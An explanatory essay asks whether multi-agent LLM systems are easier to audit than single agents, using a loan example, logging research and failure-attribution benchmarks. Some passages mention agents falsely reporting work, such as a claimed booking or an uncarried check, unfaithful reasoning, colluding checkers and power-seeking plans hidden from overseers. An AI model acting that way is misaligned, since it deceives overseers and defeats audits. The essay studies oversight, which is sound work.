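# Are Multi-Agent AI Systems Easier to Audit Than Single Models?

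## What auditing an AI system means and what each kind of system records

An AI agent is a large language model run in a loop. The model receives instructions and a task and writes the next step. A surrounding program carries out that step and returns the result to the model, which then writes another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this program scaffolding. It also connects the model to outside tools and carries memory from step to step. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that pass messages or share files while they work.

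Auditing an AI system means establishing, after the fact, what it did, which part of it did it and why, with evidence that another person can check. In many multi-agent systems, the agents write to one another in ordinary language, so anyone with access to the stored messages can follow the work from one agent to the next. This can lead people to believe that several agents are easier to audit than one model working alone. Whether they are depends on what each kind of system records and on what kind of single model they are compared with.

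### A loan application, handled twice

Suppose a lender uses three agents to decide on personal loans. A planner divides the work and writes the decision, a researcher gathers facts about the applicant, and a checker compares the draft decision with the lender's rules. One rule is that monthly debt repayments may not exceed 40% of monthly income.

An application comes in, and the planner sends the researcher a message asking for the applicant's income and debts. The researcher then makes tool calls, which are requests to run a command, search, read a file or use another program, to fetch payslips and a credit report. Income is 3,000 dollars a month and the listed repayments come to 1,290, so the researcher reports a ratio of 43%. The planner drafts a refusal, the checker replies that 43% is over the limit, and the lender turns the applicant down. But the credit report was out of date. A bank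 statement in the file proves that the applicant had just paid off a car loan that cost 240 dollars a month, so the true ratio was 35%.

The agents also produced text that they never sent. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act or answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. A model's context is everything available to it when it produces its next output, including instructions, messages, tool results and its own earlier reasoning. A transcript is the stored record of one agent's run, with its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI company Anthropic, also calls a transcript a "trace" or "trajectory". But hamel.dev's *Q: What is a trace?* (2025) uses "trace" for every step across all agents between a user's first query and the final response, and notes that vendors of logging tools define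 the word differently.

A message log is much smaller, since it holds only what the agents sent to one another. The table lists what can be stored when the three agents handle the application and when a single agent handles it with the same tools and rules.

| | Planner, researcher and checker | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A separate set for each agent, plus the application | One set, plus the application |
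| Messages between agents | Request to the researcher, its report, draft to the checker, its reply | None |
| Chain of thought | Three, each covering part of the task | One, covering the whole task |
| Tool calls and results | Spread over the transcripts of the agents that made them | All in one transcript, in order |
| Final output | Refusal with reasons | Refusal with reasons |

Messages are the only item the single agent lacks, and a message log contains nothing else. In this example, the log consists of four short texts, which include the 43% figure but not the bank statement.

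Real products have the same gap. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* documents a toolkit in which a main agent can start helper agents. The main agent passes a helper only one string of text, and the helper normally starts without the main agent's conversation. The helper's tool calls and their results stay inside its own run, which saves context because the helper can go through dozens of files without adding their content to the main conversation. Only the helper's final message goes back, and the main agent may summarise that message in its answer to the user. Someone who reads only what passed between the two agents therefore sees the request and the final message, but not the tool calls or their results. The toolkit also labels messages from inside a helper's run with the call that started it, so a developer who stores all of them can reconstruct much of the run.

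### What happened, which part did it, and why

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) imagine a company whose agent has emailed a customer's information to the wrong person. They want to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They don't ask why the system acted as it did, but a lender would struggle without that answer because US credit rules require a refusal notice to describe the "factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". To check compliance, the auditor then compares the reconstructed decision with the rule.

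A record can settle one of these matters and leave the others open. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which Agent A hands a task to Agent B, and B uses a third-party add-on that calls an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log contains B's call but not A's request or the fact that the system picked the add-on during the run. An auditor would know what happened and which component acted last, but not where the action started.

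In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe a similar problem in a system they deployed to run identity checks for a consumer credit product. A coordinating agent directed four others, which verified identity documents, fetched credit bureau data, checked which payment policy applied and decided whether the applicant needed extra verification. The first version logged its tool calls without the case number, so an auditor who started from a refused applicant could not reliably find the searches and policy checks behind the refusal. The team fixed this by adding the case number to every tool call, which required changing the interface of every existing tool. Internal audit could then rebuild the chain of tool calls for any case. This is one deployment, described by its builders, and its agents worked through a fixed sequence. I expect records to be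 harder to link where agents choose for themselves which other agents to consult.

In the loan case, the message log shows that the 43% came from the researcher. That appears to complete failure attribution, which means naming the agent and the step that caused a system to fail, but the log doesn't show why the researcher reported that figure. The researcher may never have opened the bank statement, or it may have opened it and misread it. Its standing instructions may instead have told it to treat the credit report as final, in which case the mistake belongs to whoever wrote the instructions. Each possibility calls for a different repair, and the four messages are compatible with all of them. The details that would distinguish them are hidden state, which is information that affected an agent's behaviour but is missing from the record under review. The researcher's transcript would settle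 most of the question, because it includes the instructions and the list of files opened.

Conversely, a record may contain a clear reason for something that never happened. Anthropic's testing guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, the checker might write that it compared the income figure with a bank statement when its transcript contains no call that opened one. Stated reasons may also be unfaithful, meaning that they are not the considerations that drove the behaviour. Tool calls and the state of outside systems are therefore better evidence of what happened than the agent's own text, but an auditor often has little besides that text as evidence of the reasons.

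An auditor can fully reconstruct a decision that was wrong. At the lender that Guda and colleagues describe, the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. While the new policy document waited for human sign-off, the agents kept retrieving the old one and putting customers through a check they no longer needed. Internal audit found the error, which the system's own monitoring had missed. The same paper includes a proof that a program can decide from the case number alone whether a case meets the system's control rules, provided that, among other conditions, every tool call and model call passes through the logging gate. Guda and colleagues state explicitly that this guarantees a decision can be reconstructed, not that it was correct.

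Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER* that tools which make every event visible still leave the reviewer to work out which actions, files and checks matter for a particular conclusion. Their system tries to link a claim back to the steps that support it.

### Explanation, monitoring and accountability

Auditability overlaps with explainability but differs from it. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses "explainability" for techniques that make a model's workings or predictions understandable, and notes that researchers developed most current techniques for static models. An auditor has to examine a sequence of actions, and can often establish what happened and which agent did it without knowing how the model works internally.

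Monitoring happens during a run, when someone can still stop it. The same log may serve both monitoring and auditing, but Nian and colleagues argue that blocking actions does not replace auditing, because auditors still need an explanation for each blocked action and a trace of each allowed one.

Legal accountability falls on people and organisations, so although an audit may trace the refusal to the researcher agent, the lender still has to answer for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls for every consequential action to be traceable to a human who delegated the authority for it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical decisions to the owners and approvals behind them.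 The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, which include most creditworthiness assessment, to log events automatically, and the organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. Guda and colleagues report that the high-risk duties will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026.

### Which single model?

"Single model" can mean a model that takes in a question and returns an answer, with no readable intermediate steps. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) uses a baseline close to this. One model receives an insurance application and a fixed guidebook and decides directly, without searching documents, checking for missing information or looking anything up externally. This baseline is sensible for measuring how much the added components improve underwriting, but it exaggerates the auditing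 advantage of using multiple agents. Three agents discussing income and debts will look transparent compared with a model that returns only a decision. Most of that transparency comes from the tools and the written intermediate steps, which a single agent can also have.

An answer-only model gives an auditor almost no way to check its reasons, but its inputs are easy to audit. Guda and colleagues note that when a decision is a single call to a model, an auditor can capture everything that went into it as one unit. In their own pipeline, they had to instrument the boundaries between agents to find out which document had contributed which factor.

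The fair comparison for a multi-agent system is a single agent, meaning one model instance that does the whole task, with its reasoning and tool calls on record. Reid and colleagues call this the "Single Agent Equivalent" and treat it as an essential baseline for risk analysis, since every multi-agent system inherits the failures of the agents inside it. The baseline also matters for auditing because, if the three agents' tool calls are recorded and the single model makes none, nobody can tell whether the number of agents made any difference.

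Research on performance has had a similar correction. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, suspected that multi-agent systems often scored better because they did more computation. They gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same budget of reasoning text on questions that require chaining several facts together. The single agent matched or beat the multi-agent designs at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for either to reason usefully. Their closest comparison was with a pipeline in which a planner splits the question and a series of workers solve the steps in order. Both systems reason step by step, but the pipeline puts its intermediate results into messages, while the single agent keeps them in one continuous chain.

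They also give a short mathematical argument that carries over to auditing. Let C be the full context available to a single agent, M the messages that a multi-agent system produces from it, and Y the correct answer. Because M is a function of C, possibly a partly random one, a standard result called the data processing inequality gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The messages cannot carry more information about the answer than the context they came from. Nothing in the inequality depends on Y being an answer. Let Y be the cause of a failure and C the complete transcripts of a multi-agent system, and it follows that the message log cannot contain more evidence about the cause than the transcripts do. It does not follow that one agent's transcript is better evidence than three agents' transcripts, because those come from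 different runs.

Information can also be in a record without anyone finding it. Tran and Kiela allow that a model that uses a long context poorly may do worse than a chain of agents passing on short, well-organised messages. A person reading a very long transcript may have the same problem.

An auditor also cannot assume that a single agent's reasoning is available to read. With Google's Gemini 2.5 models, Tran and Kiela found that the amount of visible reasoning from the single agent levelled off well below the budget they had requested, while the multi-agent versions, which called the model several times, produced more visible reasoning under the same budget. A fair test therefore has to give both systems the same task, model and tools, and give the auditor the same access to stored reasoning and tool results from each.

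## Three views on whether more agents make auditing easier

When a developer splits a task among several agents, the agents have to pass one another information that a single agent could process internally. Some researchers hold the decomposition view, that this exposes the system's reasoning so people can check it piece by piece. Supporters of the opacity view think delegation makes auditing harder, because responsibility and causes are spread across so many agents that no single transcript explains the result. Supporters of the records view think the number of agents matters less than what developers set the system up to record.

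These positions conflict less than they seem to, because their holders compare multi-agent systems with different things. The early arguments for decomposition compared them with a hypothetical superintelligent agent that hides its plans. Much of the case for opacity compares them with static models that make one prediction at a time. Neither comparison covers the alternative a company could actually use, which is a single agent with a stored transcript.

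### Dividing the work to bring reasoning into the open

The decomposition view is older than language-model agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) was answering people who pictured advanced AI as one self-improving agent. He proposed "comprehensive AI services" instead, in which many systems would each perform a bounded task, such as translating, planning or criticising a design, and together would cover everything the single agent could do.

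Drexler assumed that neural networks would normally be opaque, so he looked to the boundaries between them for oversight. Developers choose what information each component receives, what they train it to do and which other services it can call, and they can monitor what crosses the boundary. A component can't pass on information it never had, however it encodes its messages. If it has to call another service to get something done, the call is evidence of what it is doing. Drexler's example is a system that organises food production. Calls to services for preparing and delivering food would be unremarkable, but a call to one for synthesising neurotoxins might trigger a warning, even if nobody could read the reasoning behind it.

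In the loan example, suppose the lender removes the applicant's address from everything the checker receives, and someone later alleges that the checker marks people down for where they live. The auditor can confirm from the checker's inputs that it never had the address, without relying on its stated reasoning, though other details might still reveal the neighbourhood. If a single agent had read the whole file, the auditor would have little beyond that agent's own account of whether the address mattered. This is probably the best argument for decomposition, because it doesn't depend on the agents' honesty. The argument assumes narrow inputs, so evidence that agents regularly act on facts missing from their designated inputs, perhaps found in a shared folder or through a search tool, would count against it.

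Separate components can also be tested individually and used to review each other's work. Drexler argued that developers learn more from testing a component alone than from testing the same function inside an agent with its own goals, which might have reason to deceive them. Independent critics could then review each proposal. Critics and proposers might collude, but Drexler argued that this gets harder as the number of systems grows and their knowledge, histories and roles diverge. It is harder still if one defector can spoil the collusion, or if each system makes a single decision without seeing most of what the others do. Developers also have practical reasons to build this way, since varied proposals improve the answers and varied critics catch bad ones. Drexler acknowledged that combinations of stable components could behave unexpectedly, and wrote that the conditions for avoiding this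 needed further study.

Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, moved the argument from components to steps of reasoning. Their *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* distinguishes two ways of building a machine learning system. Developers can train the whole system on its final results, or they can divide the task into steps that people understand and supervise each step directly. The second approach resembles how engineers came to trust the James Webb Space Telescope. They had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan.

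Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) applies this to a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. The first steps are to clarify the question and search for papers. Someone then checks whether each study addresses the question, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is low enough. The last step is to summarise the studies that pass. A reviewer can check any of these steps without knowing whether the final advice is right, which helps when the answer to a question takes years to arrive. Each step must make sense independently, but one agent could do them all in a single transcript.

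Ought also describes how the advantage can disappear. MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has three neural networks. One turns the board into an internal state, another predicts how the state will change, and the last estimates the value of a position and proposes moves. The developers trained all three together to earn reward, so the predicting network's internal states need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, even though the network looks like a model of the game that someone could examine separately. Stuhlmüller and Byun write that joint training "messes with the meaning of the components", but they expect strong pressure to train most systems this way because it nearly always improves whichever score the developers track. They note that computer vision and language processing both moved from structured systems to jointly trained ones.

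The decomposition view assumes that the agents' roles keep their meaning during training. A lender could test this by training its planner, researcher and checker together on whether borrowers repay, then giving the researcher's reports to a human or to another developer's planner. If the reports had become useless to outsiders while the system's decisions improved, the agents would still appear to have separate jobs, but an auditor could no longer check those jobs separately. Research on the training side continues, and a January 2025 update to *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* notes that the idea is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

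The components Drexler described in 2019 could have exchanged any kind of data, but language models made it likely that they would exchange sentences. *The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) describes an arrangement in which some models propose plans, others criticise them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps under budgets and deadlines. Because one system writes the plan and another carries it out, the planner has to output it in a form the other system can follow. In a footnote, Drexler is more cautious about human readers, saying they may be able to interpret the plan "with caveats". A plan that another model can follow may still be unreadable to a person. Drexler's safeguard is that people can reject plans that come with poor explanations.

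His *Role Architectures*, from the same year, recommends giving language models specific roles with designated inputs and a limited set of actions. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* (July 2023), he judged that his earlier model fitted reality "quite well", although the technology had developed very differently than he had expected.

In the 2023 version, Drexler stresses that he is dividing up roles, and that large and arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of them. This weakens the case for independent checks, because a developer may use one model for every role. Suppose the researcher misreads 10% of loan files, and the checker would also misread 10% if it read them itself. If their mistakes are unrelated, both misread 1% of files. If they are copies of one model and misread the same files, both are wrong on 10%, and each of those files has an approval in the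 log. Reid and colleagues call such shared weaknesses "monoculture collapse". They also warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating them. If checkers approve wrong answers much more often than unrelated mistakes would predict, an approval in the log is weak evidence.

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their argument on readable text. They define a language agent as a system that calls a language model repeatedly and stores its observations, goals and plans in files as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants each have a written backstory and a growing file of memories. The model picks out the relevant memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, spent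 a day persuading the others to vote for him. An investigator could find out why by reading the goal and the plan in his file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that the network that writes the plan remains opaque, but a person's neurons are opaque too, and we can still understand that person's reasons.

They consider this important enough to revise an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, who gave a 40% chance that power-seeking by advanced AI, once it occurs, would grow until it permanently disempowered humanity. They suggest lowering the figure to 4%, or to 20% on a more modest reading, because people could detect plans to seek power in readable files and disable the agent. The lower figures are meant only as illustrations.

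Their argument has three premises:

- The stored sentences really do guide the agent. It would count against this if someone rewrote the stored goal and the agent carried on as before.
- The model doesn't know that its output drives an agent, so it has no reason to write anything misleading. Most current agents already fail this condition, because their instructions describe the tools they can use and the task they should carry out.
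- The model's weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so any long-term plan has to go into the files, where people can find it. An agent that pursued a consistent plan with no trace of it in its files, or that stored one under a concealed meaning, would count against this.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss a finding that older models sometimes argued for an answer the prompt had hinted at, without mentioning the hint. They reply that nobody would give a language agent a biased prompt, and that GPT-4 did not make the mistake when they tried to reproduce it. Their first point is weak for multi-agent systems, where one agent's message becomes part of another's prompt. If the planner writes "this looks like a refusal, please confirm the ratio", the researcher has received a biased prompt.

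Like the iron example, the argument from readable files applies to one agent as well as to many.

More recent support comes from people who build these systems. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology organisation who had built multi-agent tools for their own daily work. Several expected to understand the tools by following what the agents told one another. One wanted to scroll through the messages like a group chat, and another thought the interactions between agents were "really important to figure out why something happened". But some wanted more than a message log. The second person also wanted to know what information the agents had fetched and how they had picked their tools, and a third wanted to see what each agent knew when it made a decision. The study collected opinions about transparency and didn't have anyone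 diagnose a failure, so it doesn't show whether the messages would have been enough.

### Delegation as a source of opacity

Naik and colleagues are more pessimistic than those interviewees. They write that agentic architectures bring "new forms of opacity", because delegation, messages between agents and the software that coordinates the agents all make a decision harder to follow.

Zhu and colleagues give the fullest argument for this. They imagine an investigator who has a separate explanation for every part of a failed system: an image showing which pixels influenced the vision component, a list of the words that influenced the reasoning component, and a log of the tools that ran. Each may be accurate, but they come in different units, and the investigator has no guidance on how to weigh a misread pixel against a badly chosen tool.

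A common method for assigning credit fails here too. SHAP explains a prediction by measuring how much each input adds when it joins every possible combination of the others. With n parts there are 2ⁿ combinations, and the method assumes that all of them produce a meaningful result. That is reasonable for a credit score, which a model can estimate with or without the applicant's age. Agents that depend on one another are different. Suppose the lender's system reaches a decision only when the planner, researcher and checker all take part. Let N be the full set of agents, and let v(S) be 1 if a group S reaches a decision and 0 if it doesn't. The credit for agent i is

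φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that leave out i. Seven of the eight possible groups reach no decision. The only term that isn't zero is the one in which i joins the other two agents, and its weight is 2! × 0! / 3! = 1/3. Each agent therefore gets exactly one third of the credit, whichever of them misread the file.

This is a good reason not to use SHAP on a team of agents, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody can audit the team, because an auditor can also read the steps or rerun them with one thing changed. The calculation would give the same result for three indispensable parts of a single agent.

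The same goes for another of their arguments, about time. An early misperception may narrow the reasoning two steps later, influence the choice of tool two steps after that and cause a visible failure only at the seventh step. Zhu and colleagues point out that explaining any one step won't account for the whole sequence. That is true, and it is equally true of a single agent that works for an hour. Delegation also splits the steps across different transcripts. The out-of-date credit report is in the researcher's transcript, the refusal is in the planner's, and only a message containing "43%" connects them.

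Other problems they list do come from delegation. An investigator may need to know which agent divided up the goal, why another agent changed a subtask, whether two agents had the same information and whether one misunderstood the other. If a system serves many users at once, the investigator also has to work out which request each agent's step belonged to.

Responsibility can get lost in a similar way. Coordinating agents may delegate decisions to agents that delegate them again, and Zhu and colleagues warn that blame then tends to fall on a human overseer, in what they call a "moral crumple zone". At the lender, this could be a loan officer who approves refusals at the end of the day without having seen any bank statements. Poor management would explain such cases better than the number of agents if organisations that named an owner for every delegation could assign responsibility as easily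 as with a single agent.

Reid and colleagues add that some failures arise only when agents interact, so "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Besides shared weaknesses and conformity, they list errors that cascade from agent to agent, messages that lose or distort information, agents with wrong assumptions about what the others know, and agents whose separate objectives combine to produce a poor result. They mention companies where a human resources agent coordinates new hires with IT agents that grant access. Suppose the human resources agent writes "new starter confirmed" to mean that the contract is signed, but the IT agent thinks the identity checks are complete and opens the accounts. A reviewer who reads either agent's transcript alone finds nothing wrong, because the message is accurate and the response to it is reasonable.

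But a reviewer who reads both transcripts can find the misunderstanding. "No single transcript shows it" is a weaker claim than "no record shows it", and the case for opacity often relies on the weaker one. If agents influence one another only through text, and every transcript is complete, then the transcripts together contain everything that passed between them. They omit the computation inside each model, but so does a single agent's transcript. The stronger claim holds only if something else went unrecorded, such as a shared file that one agent overwrote before anyone saved it, or a transcript that belongs to another company. Reid and colleagues deliberately exclude the second case by assuming that one organisation controls how all the agents are configured and deployed.

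So far, the opacity view rests more on argument than on measurement. Zhu and colleagues reason from existing research, Reid and colleagues analyse risks rather than audits, and the interviews record what builders believe. A direct test would give reviewers complete transcripts of comparable failures, some from single agents and some from teams. If reviewers found the causes equally often and equally fast in both, that would weaken the claim that delegation itself obscures causes, while worse results with the teams would support it.

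### Records before numbers

Zhu and colleagues also report that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of the messages agents send one another, which is a problem for anyone who counts on reading them. This suggests that some of the opacity comes from how builders choose to log, which they could change.

Nian and colleagues build their position on that possibility. They consider a system auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. A defensible verdict has to establish what happened, whether it complied, who was responsible and the circumstances of the action, and it has to guarantee that nobody has altered the record. If any of these five parts is missing, the verdict is incomplete or can't be trusted.

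The centre of their argument is a short proposition. Take a rule π that a program can check, such as "the researcher must use the most recent document on file". Let F be the set of fields needed to check it, which here would include the date of the document used and the dates of the others. Let S be the steps whose records could help to decide the matter. If some field in F is missing from the record of every step in S, then

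π(L) = ⊥,

where L is the log and ⊥ means that the rule is undecidable from it. The auditor can report neither compliance nor a violation. Nian and colleagues call this result consequential but not deep, and it follows almost directly from the definitions. A lender that never logs document dates can't check this rule with three agents or with one, and storing four thousand messages instead of four won't help.

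They use this to answer people who think existing monitoring tools are enough. A dashboard may show every prompt and the name of every tool, but if it omits approvals and who made each request, an auditor cannot tell whether rules about approval were followed. They also dispute the view that better-behaved models will make auditing less important, because many failures come from changing outside services, updated add-ons, human approvals and combinations of agents. A well-aligned model in a badly instrumented system would still leave an auditor without evidence. They answer the objection that recording is expensive and invades privacy by saying that their own logging layer added only milliseconds to each action and that builders can choose what to record and protect.

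However, the number of agents may affect how hard it is to keep a complete record of who was responsible for an action, even if it makes no difference once the record is complete. Nian and colleagues list recovering the full chain of responsibility across several agents as an open problem, and their own tool records the immediate actor more reliably than whoever initiated the action. That information can be lost at each handoff. Three agents that can all message one another have 6 one-way channels between them, and ten have 90, whereas a fixed sequence of ten agents has only 9 handoffs.

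Nian and colleagues have not fully audited a deployed system, and their supporting evidence comes from tools they developed. They never compare one agent with many. Their formal results cover only rules that a program can check, so they don't cover a rule such as "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer."

The records view assumes that an auditor's questions can be answered from fields that someone can list in advance. That would look doubtful if investigators of real failures often needed information that no reasonable designer would have thought to log. The view also assumes that good records make up for any difficulty that extra agents cause. The comparison of complete transcripts described above would test that too, because a large gap between single agents and teams would mean that the number of agents matters even when the records are equally good.

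### Four points at issue

A fuller experiment would vary both the number of agents and the completeness of the record. Reviewers would look for the causes of failures in single agents and in teams, with either a thin record or a complete one. If the quality of the record made a large difference and the number of agents a small one, the records view would be right. If the number of agents mattered a great deal even with complete records, the result would favour decomposition if reviewers found teams easier to audit, or opacity if they found single agents easier.

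Such an experiment would address only some of the questions that divide the three camps: whether readers can locate causes, whether messages are truthful, whether the record is complete, and whether anyone has the capacity to read it. A log can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, it may be complete and truthful but far too long to read. Length counts against a team of agents only if one agent's transcript of the same task would be shorter.

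| Point at issue | If the decomposition view is right | If the opacity view is right | If the records view is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating causes | Readers find the faulty step more often with several agents, because they can check each handoff | Readers find it less often, because the mistake and the failure are in different transcripts | Readers do about equally well when the records are equally full |
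| Truthful messages | Messages mostly state what the agents acted on, because the recipients need that information | Agents misread and reinforce one another, so messages can mislead even when no agent deceives | Messages are reliable where the record also holds the tool results needed to check them |
| Complete records | The messages and each agent's inputs contain most of what an auditor needs | Important influences go unrecorded between agents or between companies | Completeness depends on which fields the builders chose to store |
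| Capacity to read them | Reviewers can check small, separate pieces of work | Reviewers have to connect more transcripts with every agent added | Software can check many rules, provided that the necessary fields exist |

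## Can a reader of the log find which agent and step caused a failure?

If the decomposition view is right, people can find a mistake by checking the handoffs between agents. Since 2025, researchers have tested something close to this by giving a reader, usually another language model, the log of a failed multi-agent run and asking which agent caused the failure and at which step. The best readers now name the right agent in about 70% of logs and the exact step in about half, up from about 14% in 2025. They still do badly on long logs. No known study compares these results with results from a single agent's transcripts of the same tasks.

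The logs in these studies are more detailed than the four messages in the loan example. They usually contain each agent's output in order, including tool results and sometimes reasoning.

### Defining the cause

A benchmark needs a correct answer for each log, so it needs a definition of the cause. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, based theirs on a thought experiment. Take a failed run with steps 1 to T, pick a step t at which an agent made an error, replace the error with a correct action and let the run continue from there. Let R(t) be 1 if the repaired run succeeds and 0 if it still fails. The decisive step is

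t* = min { t : R(t) = 1 },

which is the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. The responsible agent is the one that acted at t*.

Suppose the lender's researcher misreads an applicant's debts at step 12, the planner drafts a refusal at step 30 and the checker approves it at step 40. Correcting step 12 would have produced the right decision, so this definition attributes the failure to the researcher. The checker could also have prevented the failure, but its mistake came later.

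*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the failure step differently, as the earliest step after which no continuation can succeed. At step 12 the checker might still catch the error, so the failure becomes inevitable only at step 40 or later, and the blame moves to the checker or a later agent. I think both definitions are reasonable, because a lender would need to know about step 12 to stop bad figures entering the system and about step 40 to improve its final checks. But the same answer could be right under one definition and wrong under the other, so scores from the two aren't comparable.

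A third option is to credit any diagnosis that leads to a successful fix. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this by acting on the diagnosis and replaying the run. This method may reward a fix that comes well after the original mistake. Replays also need a control, because language models' outputs vary from run to run and a second attempt may succeed by luck.

### What a guess would score

Agent accuracy is the share of logs for which the reader names the responsible agent. Step accuracy is the share for which it names the exact decisive step.

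Suppose the lender adds a fourth agent to write letters, and a complicated application takes 50 steps. The planner takes 20 of them, the researcher 15, the checker 10 and the letter writer 5. A reader who picks an agent at random is right 25% of the time, and one who picks a step at random is right 2% of the time. If errors are equally likely at every step, a reader who always blames the planner names the right agent 40% of the time. A reader who knows the planner was at fault and guesses among its 20 steps finds the right one only 5% of the time.

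Naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps, and partly because a reader can name the right agent for the wrong reason. If the planner made its mistake at step 3 and the reader blames something harmless the planner did at step 44, the reader has still named the correct agent. An auditor who acted on that answer would repair the wrong thing.

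### The 2025 benchmark

Most later work uses Who&When, a benchmark built by Zhang and colleagues. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems on web research and general reasoning tasks. According to *DCFA* (2026), 126 of the runs come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled automatically. Their logs are only 5 to 10 steps long. The other 58 runs come from hand-built systems such as Magentic-One, and their logs are much longer and more varied.

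Experts read each log and labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. This is slow work, and the experts didn't always agree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) later timed three experts on logs from the same two programs. The experts needed about 14 minutes for an automatically generated log, which averaged 8 steps, and 31 minutes for a hand-built one, which averaged 33 steps. Labelling 289 logs three times each took about 346 hours.

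Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model as the reader:

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. This takes one question, but the model has to find one mistake in a long text.
- **Step by step.** The model reads the log in order and decides after each step whether the decisive error has just happened. False alarms build up. A model that wrongly flags 5% of innocent steps gets through the first 29 steps of a log without a false alarm only 23% of the time.
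- **Repeated halving.** The model decides which half of the log contains the error, then splits that half again. Fifty steps need about six decisions, but if each is right 80% of the time, all six are right only 26% of the time.

The best scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. Both are averages over four settings, covering short and long logs, with and without the task's correct answer. The agent score came from a method that read the whole log at once, and the step score came from one that read it step by step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) credits both scores to a single "best method", which makes the 2025 results look better than they were.

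Random guessing would have done fairly well on the short logs. *POIROT* (2026) uses 121 of them, of which 23 involve two agents, 89 involve three and 9 involve four. An agent picked at random would be the one that caused the failure in about 36% of these logs. In a log of 5 to 10 steps, a step picked at random would be the right one 10% to 20% of the time. Some of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested did worse than chance.

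### Progress since then

*AgenTracer* achieved an early improvement by training a small model on labelled failures. It produced these without human experts, by replaying runs with changes and by inserting faults. The model beat much larger general-purpose models on Who&When by up to 18%.

Other researchers kept general-purpose models but gave them a different task. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model identify which earlier steps each step relied on, mark the suspicious ones, and trace where each suspicious step got its information and how its output was used. The model then picks the decisive error from the steps found this way. In one log, a web-browsing agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant compared two rankings at step 16, and the system answered at step 19 that they shared five films. The correct answer was six. The table contained the missing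 film, but the assistant had left it out, so step 16 was the decisive error.

With the model GLM-5.2, this method found the agent in 72.3% of Who&When logs and the exact step in 52.7%. When the same model read each log all at once, it found the step in only 17.9%. The links between steps seem to matter a great deal, because step accuracy fell to 40.2% when Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps but removed the links showing how errors spread. This casts doubt on the idea that a reviewer can check each piece of work separately, since a step can look fine until someone compares it with what the agent had been given.

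Newer models also do much better without any special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked several leading models which agent and step caused the failure. The table compares some of their results with those of Deng and colleagues and of *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which repeatedly improved a small model together with the program that runs it.

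| Reader | Short logs: agent / step | Long logs: agent / step | All logs: agent / step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best methods in 2025 (Zhang and colleagues) | – | – | 53.5% / 14.2% (average of settings) |
| Small trained model (*CoEvo-RSI*) | 62.2% / 44.7% | 68.4% / 29.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 65.1% / 52.4% | 67.9% / 35.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 61.9% / 46.0% | 78.6% / 39.3% | – |
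| Claude Opus 5, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7% / 50.8% | 82.1% / 35.7% | – |
| GLM-5.2 with dependency tracing (Deng and colleagues) | – | – | 72.3% / 52.7% |

Small differences in the table mean little. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs, so a single long log changes the score on long logs by 3.6 points. Stronger models have come out since, and nobody seems to have combined the best models with dependency tracing, so current systems can probably do better than the table shows.

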